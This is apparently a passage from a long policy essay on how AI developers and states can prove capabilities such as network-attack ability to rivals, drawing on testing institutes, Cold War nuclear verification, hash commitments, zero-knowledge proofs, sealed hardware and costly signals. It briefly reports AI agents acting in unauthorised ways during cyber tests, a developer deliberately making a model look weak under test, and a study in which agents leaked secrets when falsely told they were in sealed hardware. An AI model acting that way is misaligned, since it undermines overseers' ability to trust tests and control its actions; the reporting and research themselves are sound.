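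The partners' repairs may convince a rival more than their statements do. A company wouldn't rush out hundreds of repairs just to make Anthropic look good, and a rival can examine the changes to any program whose code is public. But the rival still has to take Anthropic's word that an AI found the flaws, and the repairs can help it attack anyone who hasn't installed them.

Each extra witness also makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 organisations independently had a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider use the model, the chance that at least one did would be about 40 percent. Anthropic could limit the damage by letting participants use the model over the internet without giving them the weights. An intruder could then collect outputs, but only until Anthropic noticed and closed the account.

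OpenAI may have learned little from the announcement. On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, which it also planned to release only to a small group of companies. By October Anthropic was inviting security professionals to apply for one of three levels of access, which made the group of possible witnesses much larger.

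### Professional testers

A professional tester can run the same tests on several developers' models and report both failures and successes. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and within about two years the institute had studied more than 30 leading systems.

One of AISI's tests, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But AISI acknowledged that its test networks had no active defenders and that models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI found that Mythos couldn't reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

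The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete a simulated attack of this kind.

The conditions of such a test affect what a rival can learn from it. If the rival wants to know what the developer could do, or what a thief could do with the weights, the institute should switch off the model's safeguards. If no defenders are trying to stop the attack, success is weaker evidence that the model could attack a real network that people are actively defending.

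An institute also has to decide whether to publish how much an attack cost. Defenders need this figure because an attacker who can afford one cheap attack can probably afford thousands. But a competing laboratory can also use it to learn how efficient the model is, which it couldn't learn from an announcement that the model had passed.

Private firms do similar work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of challenges, one of which involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On that set, the success rate rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. This result gives a rival a rough upper limit on Astra's ability, at least under the test conditions.

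### Would a rival believe an allied institute?

Britain is a close ally of the United States, so a Chinese official might suspect its institute of exaggerating an American model's abilities to frighten China, or of understating them to keep China from reacting. Chinese military researchers connected DeepMind's work with American state power, and a Chinese state newspaper quoted an expert who saw Anthropic's accusations of distillation as an attempt to hold China back. None of them was discussing the institute, but officials who think this way would probably want more evidence than the institute's own statements.

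Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can break into hardened networks. An honest institute would report success 95 percent of the time if the model could do it and 5 percent of the time if it couldn't, so a report of success should raise the rival's estimate to 95 percent. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the institute would announce success regardless of the result, its estimate should rise only to 65 percent. A second report from another institute under the same political orders would add little.

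The institute's record can make its reports more credible. In April it reported that Mythos had important limits and acknowledged that its tests lacked defenders. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had (AISI). An institute that existed to advertise American AI would have been less likely to publish these findings. But a rival may still worry that the institute would lie if the stakes were high enough.

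The institute could offer stronger evidence by giving the rival a copy of an old test network. The rival could run models it can buy or download on the network and check whether it got the scores the institute had published. This wouldn't prove the result for an unreleased model, but it would show that the institute had scored other models honestly and that the test was as hard as the institute claimed. The institute would have to retire the network afterwards, since the rival could train its own models on it.

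A developer also has to consider what the institute could leak. In the tests on The Last Ones, the institute let some models use up to 100 million tokens in a single attempt. A spy who copied the records of a few such attempts would have detailed examples of how the model plans and carries out an attack. The model itself can also behave in unauthorised ways, as an AI agent did during a routine cyber test that the institute has reported on. In October, the institute described changes it had made to the security of its testing (AISI).

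### Measuring each other's nuclear tests in 1988

If a rival trusts only its own experts, the developer can let them observe the capability. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) banned underground tests larger than 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to check the size of an explosion delayed its ratification. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how the two governments agreed to explode one bomb in Nevada and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, with scientists from both countries measuring each explosion.

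The American method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The explosion destroyed the cable from the bottom up, and scientists could calculate the yield from how fast it shortened, a Los Alamos director told the Nuclear Museum. The White House (1988) hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept this method for routine use.

In *Interview with Troy Ernest Wade II, June 16, 2004*, Wade (2004) recalls the talks as an American negotiator. The Americans needed a perfectly straight hole about 30 metres from the bomb, but the Soviets said they couldn't drill one. The Americans offered to drill it themselves. Wade expected the offer to end the talks, but the Soviets agreed, so the United States flew a drilling rig and crew into the middle of the Soviet Union. Wade said this cost about $12 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists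 Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the American test cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring equipment.

Both sides worried that the visitors might measure more than the yield. Wade says the instruments could also reveal information about the bomb's design. An earlier treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions dealt with a similar problem by requiring the visitors to bring two complete sets of equipment. The hosts could take everything apart to look for hidden instruments, and then choose which set the visitors would use.

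After the experiment, the two countries wrote detailed protections into a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty:

- The visitors fitted their cables with a device, supplied by the hosts, that blocked any signal unrelated to the yield. Both sides had approved the type of device, and each could test it while the other watched.
- Both sides put seals on the recording rooms, and neither could remove the seals alone.
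- The visitors could inspect and measure the outside of the container that held the bomb.
- The hosts took any photographs the visitors asked for, and received a copy of the visitors' measurements.
- If the hosts planned a test with an unusual layout, the visitors could demand a standard one for comparison.

These rules protected the bomb's design, but the visit still revealed information about the scientists that no device could block. American intelligence had known little about the people in the Soviet weapons programme. When the physicist Viktor Mikhailov and other Soviet scientists arrived in Nevada, their hosts realised they were better than expected. "We ought to worry more," Wade remembers thinking. Both delegations included intelligence officers.

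The experiment achieved its main purpose. After the second explosion, the American government said the tests had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not too intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The two countries ratified the treaty in 1990, though the measurements weren't the only reason, since relations between them were already improving.

### The warhead in the Black Sea

In July 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead. The two governments were arguing about whether anyone could verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles aboard ships. The US Navy opposed inspections of its ships, so a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, organised the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

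The Soviet Navy left a single nuclear missile aboard the cruiser *Slava* and showed the Americans where to place their detector on its launch tube. Neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders so close to a warhead with such a precise instrument, according to *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990). The head of one Soviet weapons laboratory had strongly objected, but Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the navy to provide the warhead, according to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011).

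Radioactive materials give off gamma rays with characteristic energies, so the detector could identify what was inside the launch tube. It found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. It also found traces of another form of uranium that showed the Soviet Union was recycling uranium from its reactors to make bombs. The inspectors didn't need to know that to confirm that the missile was nuclear.

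The hosts had limited the measurement to ten minutes, and a KGB officer watched the Americans to enforce the limit. Thomas Cochran and Steve Fetter got around it by adding periods for "setup" and "calibration". The detector kept recording during these periods, so they left with about 24 minutes of data.

In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990), Fetter, Cochran and colleagues tried to work out the warhead's design from these data and found that many designs fitted. They concluded that such a short measurement could not reveal sensitive details. Russian weapons laboratories later disagreed. Cochran was also told that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had compared the data with a library of American warhead designs and identified the general type of bomb. He didn't think this harmed Soviet security. But it shows that the hosts had to consider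 what experts with secret knowledge could learn from the data, including experts who never came aboard.

Fetter and colleagues suggested a detector that would record only a few narrow energy ranges. Inspectors could still confirm that a warhead was present but would have much less data to analyse.

The Soviet Union also revealed one of its own capabilities that day, when its scientists detected the warhead from a helicopter up to 76 metres away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the system, which the Soviet Navy operated from ships. Months later, Soviet scientists told Cochran that the navy had used it to spy on American ships and could count the unshielded warheads on their decks almost exactly. The United States could have responded by shielding them.

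The experiment didn't immediately change American policy. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the head of the American armed forces, still argued that nobody had found an effective way to verify limits. In 1991 both countries decided to remove these weapons from their surface ships, without inspections.

### What an inspection of an AI system would need

Suppose a developer wants to prove to a rival's inspectors that its AI can break into well-defended networks. If the inspectors watched the AI work, they would see its methods, and if they supplied the target network, they could record everything the AI did there.

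The nuclear protocol suggests a way to prevent this. The inspectors could bring two identical copies of each target network, and the hosts could choose one and take the other apart to look for hidden recorders. The chosen copy would run in a room with no outside connection and both sides' seals on the door. A simple device would report only whether the system had reached a certain file in time. The hosts would then erase everything else while the inspectors watched.

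The inspectors wouldn't need many results. Suppose a strong system breaks into 80 percent of such networks and a weak one breaks into 20 percent. The two sides agree to test the system on five networks and to require at least four break-ins for a pass. A strong system would pass about 74 percent of the time and a weak one less than 1 percent. If the rival initially put the chance that the system was strong at 25 percent, a pass should raise its estimate to about 97 percent. The inspectors would learn only whether the system broke into each network. But a strong system would still fail about one time in four, and the developer might look weaker than it was.

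The inspectors would also need to know how hard the networks were to break into, especially if the hosts had helped choose the software. They could run a well-known open-weight model on the same networks, much as the nuclear inspectors could ask for a standard explosion to compare with an unusual one. The networks should contain flaws made for the test, because a system that used a real, unknown flaw would reveal it to the inspectors, who could then use it in attacks.

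It would be harder to prove that an AI had done the work. A nuclear explosion releases the same energy whoever sets it off, but a team of human hackers could be controlling the supposed AI from another building. Cutting every outside connection would rule this out only if the model ran entirely inside the sealed room, where its weights would be close to the inspectors. A short time limit would also help, because people can't work as fast as a large group of AI agents, though the hackers could have prepared some of the attack in advance.

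Even a perfect inspection would cause an existence leak, because a rival without a comparable AI system would learn from people it trusted that one could exist. This was not a problem in 1988, when both countries had been testing nuclear weapons for decades and already knew that a bomb was possible.

Rivals would also need to prepare well in advance. The two superpowers carried out the first explosion eight months after their summit agreement of December 1987, and they had been developing measuring equipment since 1976. A leading AI developer may lose its lead in less time, so the two sides would have to build the equipment and agree on the rules before either had a system to show.

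## Hash commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and sealed hardware

Human inspectors remember what they see, so a developer that lets them examine an AI system closely can't take that knowledge back. Cryptography and specially built chips can do some of the inspectors' work without this problem. With them, a developer can prove that it had a secret document by a certain time, prove a statement about a secret file, or run a test whose details neither side can read.

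### Dating a secret document

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find a second file with the same code. A developer can use this to make a *hash commitment*:

1. It writes a document, such as a report of a software flaw.
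2. It calculates the document's code and publishes only the code.
3. When the secret no longer matters, it publishes the document, which cryptographers call opening the commitment.
4. Anyone can calculate the code again and check that it matches.

The blog Kalzumeus advises readers to compare the result with a copy of the code posted somewhere that nobody can edit.

Anthropic used this method when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. More than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so Anthropic couldn't describe them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) instead lists 15 SHA-3 hashes of secret reports and working attacks, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen.

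Until Anthropic reveals the file behind a code, the code shows only that some file existed on that date. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files "could be empty."

A commitment to a short document may not even keep it secret. Suppose a developer commits to the sentence "We have broken P-256." A rival could list 1,000 algorithms, write the sentence in 100 wordings for each, calculate the codes, which takes an ordinary computer about a second, and look for a match. Nora Foundation's *Cryptographic Hashing* describes the same problem with phone numbers and dates. The developer can prevent it by adding a long random number to the document, because the rival would then have to guess the number too.

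Commitments are most useful for settling who knew what and when. A laboratory that published a commitment to a proof on the day it found it could later show that it hadn't copied a competitor's, which would answer questions like the one about the date of OpenAI's VP ≠ VNP proof. Similarly, if a state committed to an exploit in January and the rival happened to fix the flaw in June, the state could open the commitment and prove that it had held a working attack for five months. It would lose little, because the exploit would no longer work.

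The rival should also count the commitments that the developer never opens. A developer that doesn't know which of 16 algorithms is weak could commit to 16 documents, each naming a different algorithm, and later open only the correct one.

### What became of Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic promised to replace each code with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers. For flaws it had already reported on April 7, the deadline was August 20. The post still showed all 15 codes in mid-July, and it's unclear how many Anthropic has replaced since.

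In May Anthropic started a much larger ledger of commitments. By November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software makers, who had fixed 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). Two of the published flaws appear to match flaws from April. One let attackers bypass identity checks in a cryptography library, and the other was in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart. But a matching description isn't enough to open a commitment. The ledger uses longer codes, which Anthropic calculates from documents in a standard format, so only the original files can open the April codes.

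According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a ledger entry at first has only a code and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once it has told the software's makers, and the full document when the waiting period ends. It never deletes a code, even if it withdraws the finding, so outsiders can see how many findings didn't hold up.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has used the ledger to check Anthropic's claims. In June, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he counted 27 opened findings and another ten still closed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. He later counted 202 repaired flaws and 245 withdrawn findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), though some withdrawals are harmless, because correcting a document gives it a new code and a new entry. Of the flaws that both Claude and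 the software's makers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical and the makers 51.3 percent, a difference that readers couldn't have discovered from the April announcement.

The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a code first appeared in public. A sceptical rival should count only from the first day it could have copied the code.

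### Proving a statement without showing the evidence

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret behind it. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he shows them again, Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

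Computers can produce a similar proof that a program ran correctly on a secret input. The security company Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the answer was 5 but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Anyone can check such a proof without questioning the person who made it.

### Google's hidden circuits

A quantum computer runs a *circuit*, a list of elementary operations on units called qubits. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography by a factor of about ten. Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he wanted to publish it, as researchers in this field usually do. Others questioned whether that was wise, because some companies might not replace their encryption before someone built a large enough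 quantum computer.

As a compromise, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published the attack's resource requirements on March 30, 2026, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, but replaced the circuits with a zero-knowledge proof. One version of the attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A *logical qubit* is an error-corrected unit made of hundreds of physical qubits. A *Toffoli gate* is a resource-intensive operation that largely determines how long an attack takes. Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate, could complete the attack in minutes, but nobody has built a machine that large.

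*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* proves a narrower statement, which is that Google has a circuit of a given size that performs one step of the attack correctly on most inputs. This step, called point addition, accounts for most of the cost, and the full attack repeats it 28 times. The proof works as follows:

1. Google publishes a program that simulates a circuit. Ordinary computers can do this for the type of circuit Google used.
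2. The program calculates a hash of the secret circuit and uses it to choose 9,024 test inputs.
3. It runs the circuit on every input and stops if an answer is wrong. It also counts the qubits and operations.
4. Google publishes a proof that the program finished and that the circuit stayed within the stated limits.

If Google had chosen the inputs itself, it could have picked ones that a faulty circuit happened to get right. Deriving the inputs from the circuit's hash prevents this, but a cheat could still make trivial changes to the circuit and draw new inputs until it passed. With 300 inputs, a circuit that was wrong one time in a hundred would pass about once in 20 attempts. With 9,024 inputs, its chance of passing is less than one in 10³⁹ per attempt, which is too small for retrying to help.

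Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* notes that the proof doesn't cover the rest of the attack, which relies on published methods, or the estimate of how large a machine the attack would need. Other researchers can confirm the claim but can't study the circuit or improve it. The proof also depends on elliptic curves, so it would stop being convincing once someone could run the attack.

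Google still had good reasons to try the method. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) point out that a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so an unsupported estimate could do harm even if it were wrong. Publishing the circuits would supply the evidence but also give attackers instructions. Owners of cryptocurrency could use the proof to check how urgently they needed to change their encryption.

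### A forged proof

Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a proof of a circuit that seemed to need fewer qubits than either of Google's and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that Google's checking program had errors in how it read circuits and counted their operations. The mathematics correctly showed that the program had accepted a secret input, but the program should have rejected that input. Nobody could have told the forgery from a genuine proof by examining it.

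Google corrected the program, and its own results were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs move trust from one place to another. Readers had to trust software instead of a physicist's estimate.

Such errors matter more between rival states, because a government could plant one on purpose. Its rival would be safer writing the checking program itself, although the government would then have to make sure the program didn't reveal the secret. Trail of Bits found the errors only because Google had published its program with clear instructions, so a rival has little reason to believe a result if the developer keeps its checking program private.

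### The secret lasts 63 days

On June 1 André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that require nearly the same resources as Google's. Ivezic (2026) compares the two sets in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. The table gives the resources required for one point addition and includes the forged proof.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
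|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits (forged) | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits use slightly more qubits than Google's but about 10% fewer gates. He had found the main idea in Google's earlier papers. The most computationally demanding part of point addition is a multiplication, and Gidney's team had already published a better way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Gidney knew that anyone who read both papers might make the connection, and had not expected the secret to last the year.

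Gidney has abandoned the method and thinks researchers should publish openly. He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts attention, and in a field as small as quantum computing could easily lead to a hundred times as many people working on the problem. Knowing that a solution exists can also be enough to find it. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals and spies can also learn from the proof whom to threaten. Gidney thinks it would be "idiotic" to publish one if quantum computers could already run the attack and nobody else knew how.

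The proof never leaked the circuits, but it probably made the leak of their existence worse. An announcement without a proof would also have attracted attention, but some competitors would have doubted it and hesitated to spend months on the problem. The proof showed them that the effort could succeed. Google could have given them a less precise target by proving a looser limit, such as 2,000 qubits, though companies would then have had a poorer estimate of the danger.

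Whether 63 days is long enough depends on why the developer wants secrecy. Google plans to finish changing its own encryption by 2029, so two months made little difference. A laboratory that needed two weeks to fix a software flaw would have had plenty of time.

### Proving what a hidden model can do

The same mathematics could prove an AI model's test score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the model on a test, and then proves that a model with that hash gave each answer. Outsiders can check the score without seeing the weights, though they learn the general type of model. Rivals could train on the answers if the developer published them all, so the paper also describes a further proof that reveals only the score.

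A developer could publish the hash of its model's weights on Monday, let its rival write the test questions on Tuesday, and then give a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that hash produced the answers. This would solve two problems with ordinary tests. The model couldn't have memorised the answers, because any further training would change the hash. The developer also couldn't pass off the work of human hackers as the model's.

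The main obstacle is that proving an answer takes far more computing than producing it, and a language model needs a separate proof for each token it writes. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including a language model designed to imitate GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Suppose a model wrote 10 million tokens during a simulated attack, a tenth of the maximum that Britain's AI Security Institute allowed in its tests. If each proof took one second, one computer would need almost four months to prove the whole attack, and a leading model's proofs would probably take much longer.

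The developer can run the model first and make the proofs afterwards, so it could spread the work of making them over many computers. It could also commit to a record of the whole attack, to prevent later changes, and then let the rival demand proofs for a random sample of tokens. If the developer had faked 5 percent of 10 million tokens, a sample of 100 would detect this more than 99 percent of the time. But if human hackers had written only 1,000 tokens at the most difficult moments, a sample of the same size would detect this about 1 percent of the time. Random checks are therefore better at showing that a model did most of the work than at showing that it did the hardest part.

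### Comparing warheads without learning their design

Zero-knowledge proofs can also be physical. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that would show whether two warheads were the same without revealing anything else about them. The detector on the *Slava*, by contrast, recorded more than the inspectors needed.

A machine fires neutrons at the warhead, and detectors on the far side count the ones that get through. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the hosts secretly preload each detector with the number that would bring a genuine warhead's count up to an agreed total. If the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector, the hosts preload that detector with 700. When the warhead is genuine, every detector finishes at about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about its design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through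 to that detector, it shows 1,150.

The hosts might try to hide the fake by preloading 550. To prevent this, the inspectors have the hosts prepare two sets of detectors, then randomly choose which set to use on the disputed warhead and which to use on one they already trust. If the hosts prepare one set to suit each warhead, they have an even chance of escaping detection. If they prepare both sets to suit the fake, the trusted warhead gives the wrong total. After ten rounds, their chance of escaping detection every time is about one in a thousand.

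The inspectors need a warhead they can trust, which they might take from a missile in service that they pick at random. Comparing AI models is easier in one respect, because exact copies of a model's weights have the same hash. But changing one number in the weights produces a completely different hash, so hashes can't show that two models are nearly the same.

### Testing a model inside a sealed chip

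*Sealed hardware* is a processor that runs a program in memory its operator can't read or alter. Engineers call it a *trusted execution environment*. The chip also produces an *attestation*, a statement of exactly which program it ran, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in.

To prove that its AI can break into well-defended networks, a developer could load encrypted weights into a sealed machine while the rival loaded its own encrypted test networks. A program that both sides had read in advance would run the attack, report a pass or a fail, and delete everything else. The developer wouldn't see the rival's networks, and the rival wouldn't see how the AI attacked them. The test would need far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip would run the model without having to generate a proof.

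Both sides would have to trust the chip instead. If an American company made it, the Chinese government might suspect that American agencies had a copy of the signing key and could forge the result. The developer would worry that a Chinese chip might secretly copy the weights. The two sides could run the test on chips from both countries and accept only matching results. This would protect against forgery but not theft, because each extra chip that held the weights would be another place to steal them.

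### An answer to Arrow's paradox

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes how sealed hardware could let an inventor show an idea without giving it away. The seller and the buyer each send an AI agent into the machine. The seller's agent reveals the whole invention, and the buyer's agent examines it and makes an offer. If they agree, the machine releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise it deletes the conversation and everything the buyer's agent learned, which would be impossible with a human negotiator.

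Suppose an idea is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, but only 40 if the seller develops it alone. Without protection, the buyer could take whatever the seller disclosed, so the seller discloses nothing and gets 40. In the sealed machine, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the seller gets 70 and the buyer gets 30.

Stephenson and colleagues prefer this to a zero-knowledge proof because a buyer may not know which questions to ask. In their example, someone who wants a forklift accepts proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, pays for it, and then discovers that the product is an elephant. A government that accepts proof of one test score takes a similar risk. It could instead send an AI inspector into the machine to examine the developer's model freely, ask follow-up questions and report only a verdict. If the machine released only a single yes or no, the inspector couldn't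 smuggle out much else.

But no sealed hardware is perfectly secure, and hackers have repeatedly broken into such chips. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the secret among machines from different providers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to steal it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each provider's breach and *C* the penalty each provider pays if anyone is caught. The most valuable secret the arrangement can protect is worth

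k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 50% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $10 million. If three providers would have to conspire, the limit rises to $210 million.

The formula is much less encouraging for rival states. A company that stole an AI model on its government's orders might be rewarded instead of penalized, and if *C* is zero, the limit is zero too, however many providers take part. A state might also value a rival's best model at many billions of dollars. Sealed hardware is more promising for secrets that soon lose their value, or for chips kept in a building that both sides guard.

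The AI agents are another weak point. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act as a seller's agent and measured how much of an invention each disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The researchers told the models that they were or weren't running in sealed hardware and sometimes let them check, though none of them actually were.

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
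|---|---|
| It is not in sealed hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in sealed hardware, with no means of checking | 0.45 |
| It is in sealed hardware, and the check passes | 0.47 |
| It is supposedly in sealed hardware, but the check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than they had on the unsupported claim alone, and three disclosed less. On average, an unsupported claim of safety had almost as much effect as a claim with proof. A rival might therefore get secrets out of a careless agent by telling it that the machine it was running in was sealed. A developer would do better to have ordinary software verify the machine before the agent receives any secrets.

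### The model that stays hidden

Each of these methods applies to a particular document, circuit, warhead or model, so, like a live demonstration, it sets only a minimum for the rival's estimate of the other side's capabilities. Inspectors who had compared a thousand warheads would still not know about another one in a building they hadn't visited.

A developer can also make a model look weak on purpose, for example by testing it without the harness and settings that bring out its best performance. A zero-knowledge proof of the lower score would still be valid.

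Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a laboratory has an unreleased model that can break into the rival's networks. The laboratory then proves that its public model can't. If the laboratory would have offered the public model for testing whether or not it had the unreleased one, the rival's estimate should stay at 30 percent.

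## Costly signals and the proof of restraint

Technical proof can show what a particular AI system does, but a rival also wants to know what a state is hiding and what it intends. A state can give some evidence of this through a *costly signal*, an act that requires too much sacrifice for a weaker or less sincere state to imitate.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in 1997, and Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more. The four kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

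| Signal | When the sender pays | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to defend an ally | Publicly committing to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base abroad | Building large test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | Continually accounting for the use of AI chips |
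| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters before a threatened war | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

Real signals often combine several of these. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which would be expensive for as long as it lasted. He also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which would be useful only if there was a war. Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and soon afterwards Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement. He learned nothing from these preparations about how American weapons worked. But he had also just learned that American forces were on higher alert, so we can't tell how much the hospital report influenced him.

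### Do rivals notice the cost?

Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each participant read about a country that threatened to go to war over territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
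|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made a threat more believable only if the country could recover that cost by carrying out the threat. High costs helped more, although the difference between no cost and high installment costs could be due to chance. It's risky to compare one kind of signal with another, because the ratings already differed when the cost was zero. The wording of each scenario probably affected the ratings.

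In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) randomly made some players more determined than others. The determined players were more likely to sink costs to show it, but they overestimated how often their opponents would back down.

People can also trust a costly signal too much. In *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley 2024), people more often trusted promises that had taken more effort to make, even though the people making them were no more trustworthy.

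Governments seem to make little use of pure sunk costs as signals. Altman and Quek reviewed the examples in the main academic literature for *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that states prefer to spend money on something useful, such as improving their chances of winning or paying some of the costs of a war in advance. By the same logic, a state that wants to look serious about AI would do better to build a data centre than to waste the money.

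These experiments mostly concern threats, and the participants weren't national leaders in a crisis. A state that has sent a costly signal should still find out how its rival interpreted it. CSET suggests discussing signals with rivals beforehand and practising with them in crisis exercises.

### Showing strength by giving something up

In July 1862, after a series of Union defeats in the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln proposed freeing the slaves in Confederate-held territory. Secretary of State William Seward warned that Britain and France, which wanted to intervene on the Confederate side, would see this as an act of desperation. Lincoln waited until the Union had won the battle of Antietam.

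In *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, Reich (2022) calls this delay a *handicap*. A state gives up something that would help it win to show it expects to win anyway. In Reich's model, stronger states choose larger handicaps, and their rivals are more likely to back down.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. One state has a 0.7 chance of winning if it is strong and a 0.5 chance if it is weak, but its rival doesn't know which it is. The rival would concede 80 to a state it knew was strong and 60 to one it knew was weak, so a weak state would like to demand 80 too. To make this bluff unprofitable, the rival has to respond to a demand for 80 by going to war half the time.

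Now suppose the state can give up some of its forces, which would reduce its chance of winning to 0.65 if it is strong and to 0.1 if it is weak. The rival would concede 75 to a strong state with this handicap. A weak state that accepted the same handicap would gain nothing from a war on average, so the rival needs to fight only 20 percent of the time to discourage bluffing. The strong state's expected payoff is 71, compared with 70 without the handicap, and war is much less likely.

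A state with a secret AI system for attacking networks might similarly withdraw some bombers from a disputed region. The rival would see the state give up a known advantage but wouldn't learn which networks the AI could attack. However, the rival might attribute the withdrawal to budget cuts, or start looking for whatever made the bombers unnecessary. Lincoln's signal wasn't entirely successful either, because British newspapers mocked the proclamation as his "last card."

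### Replacing encryption early

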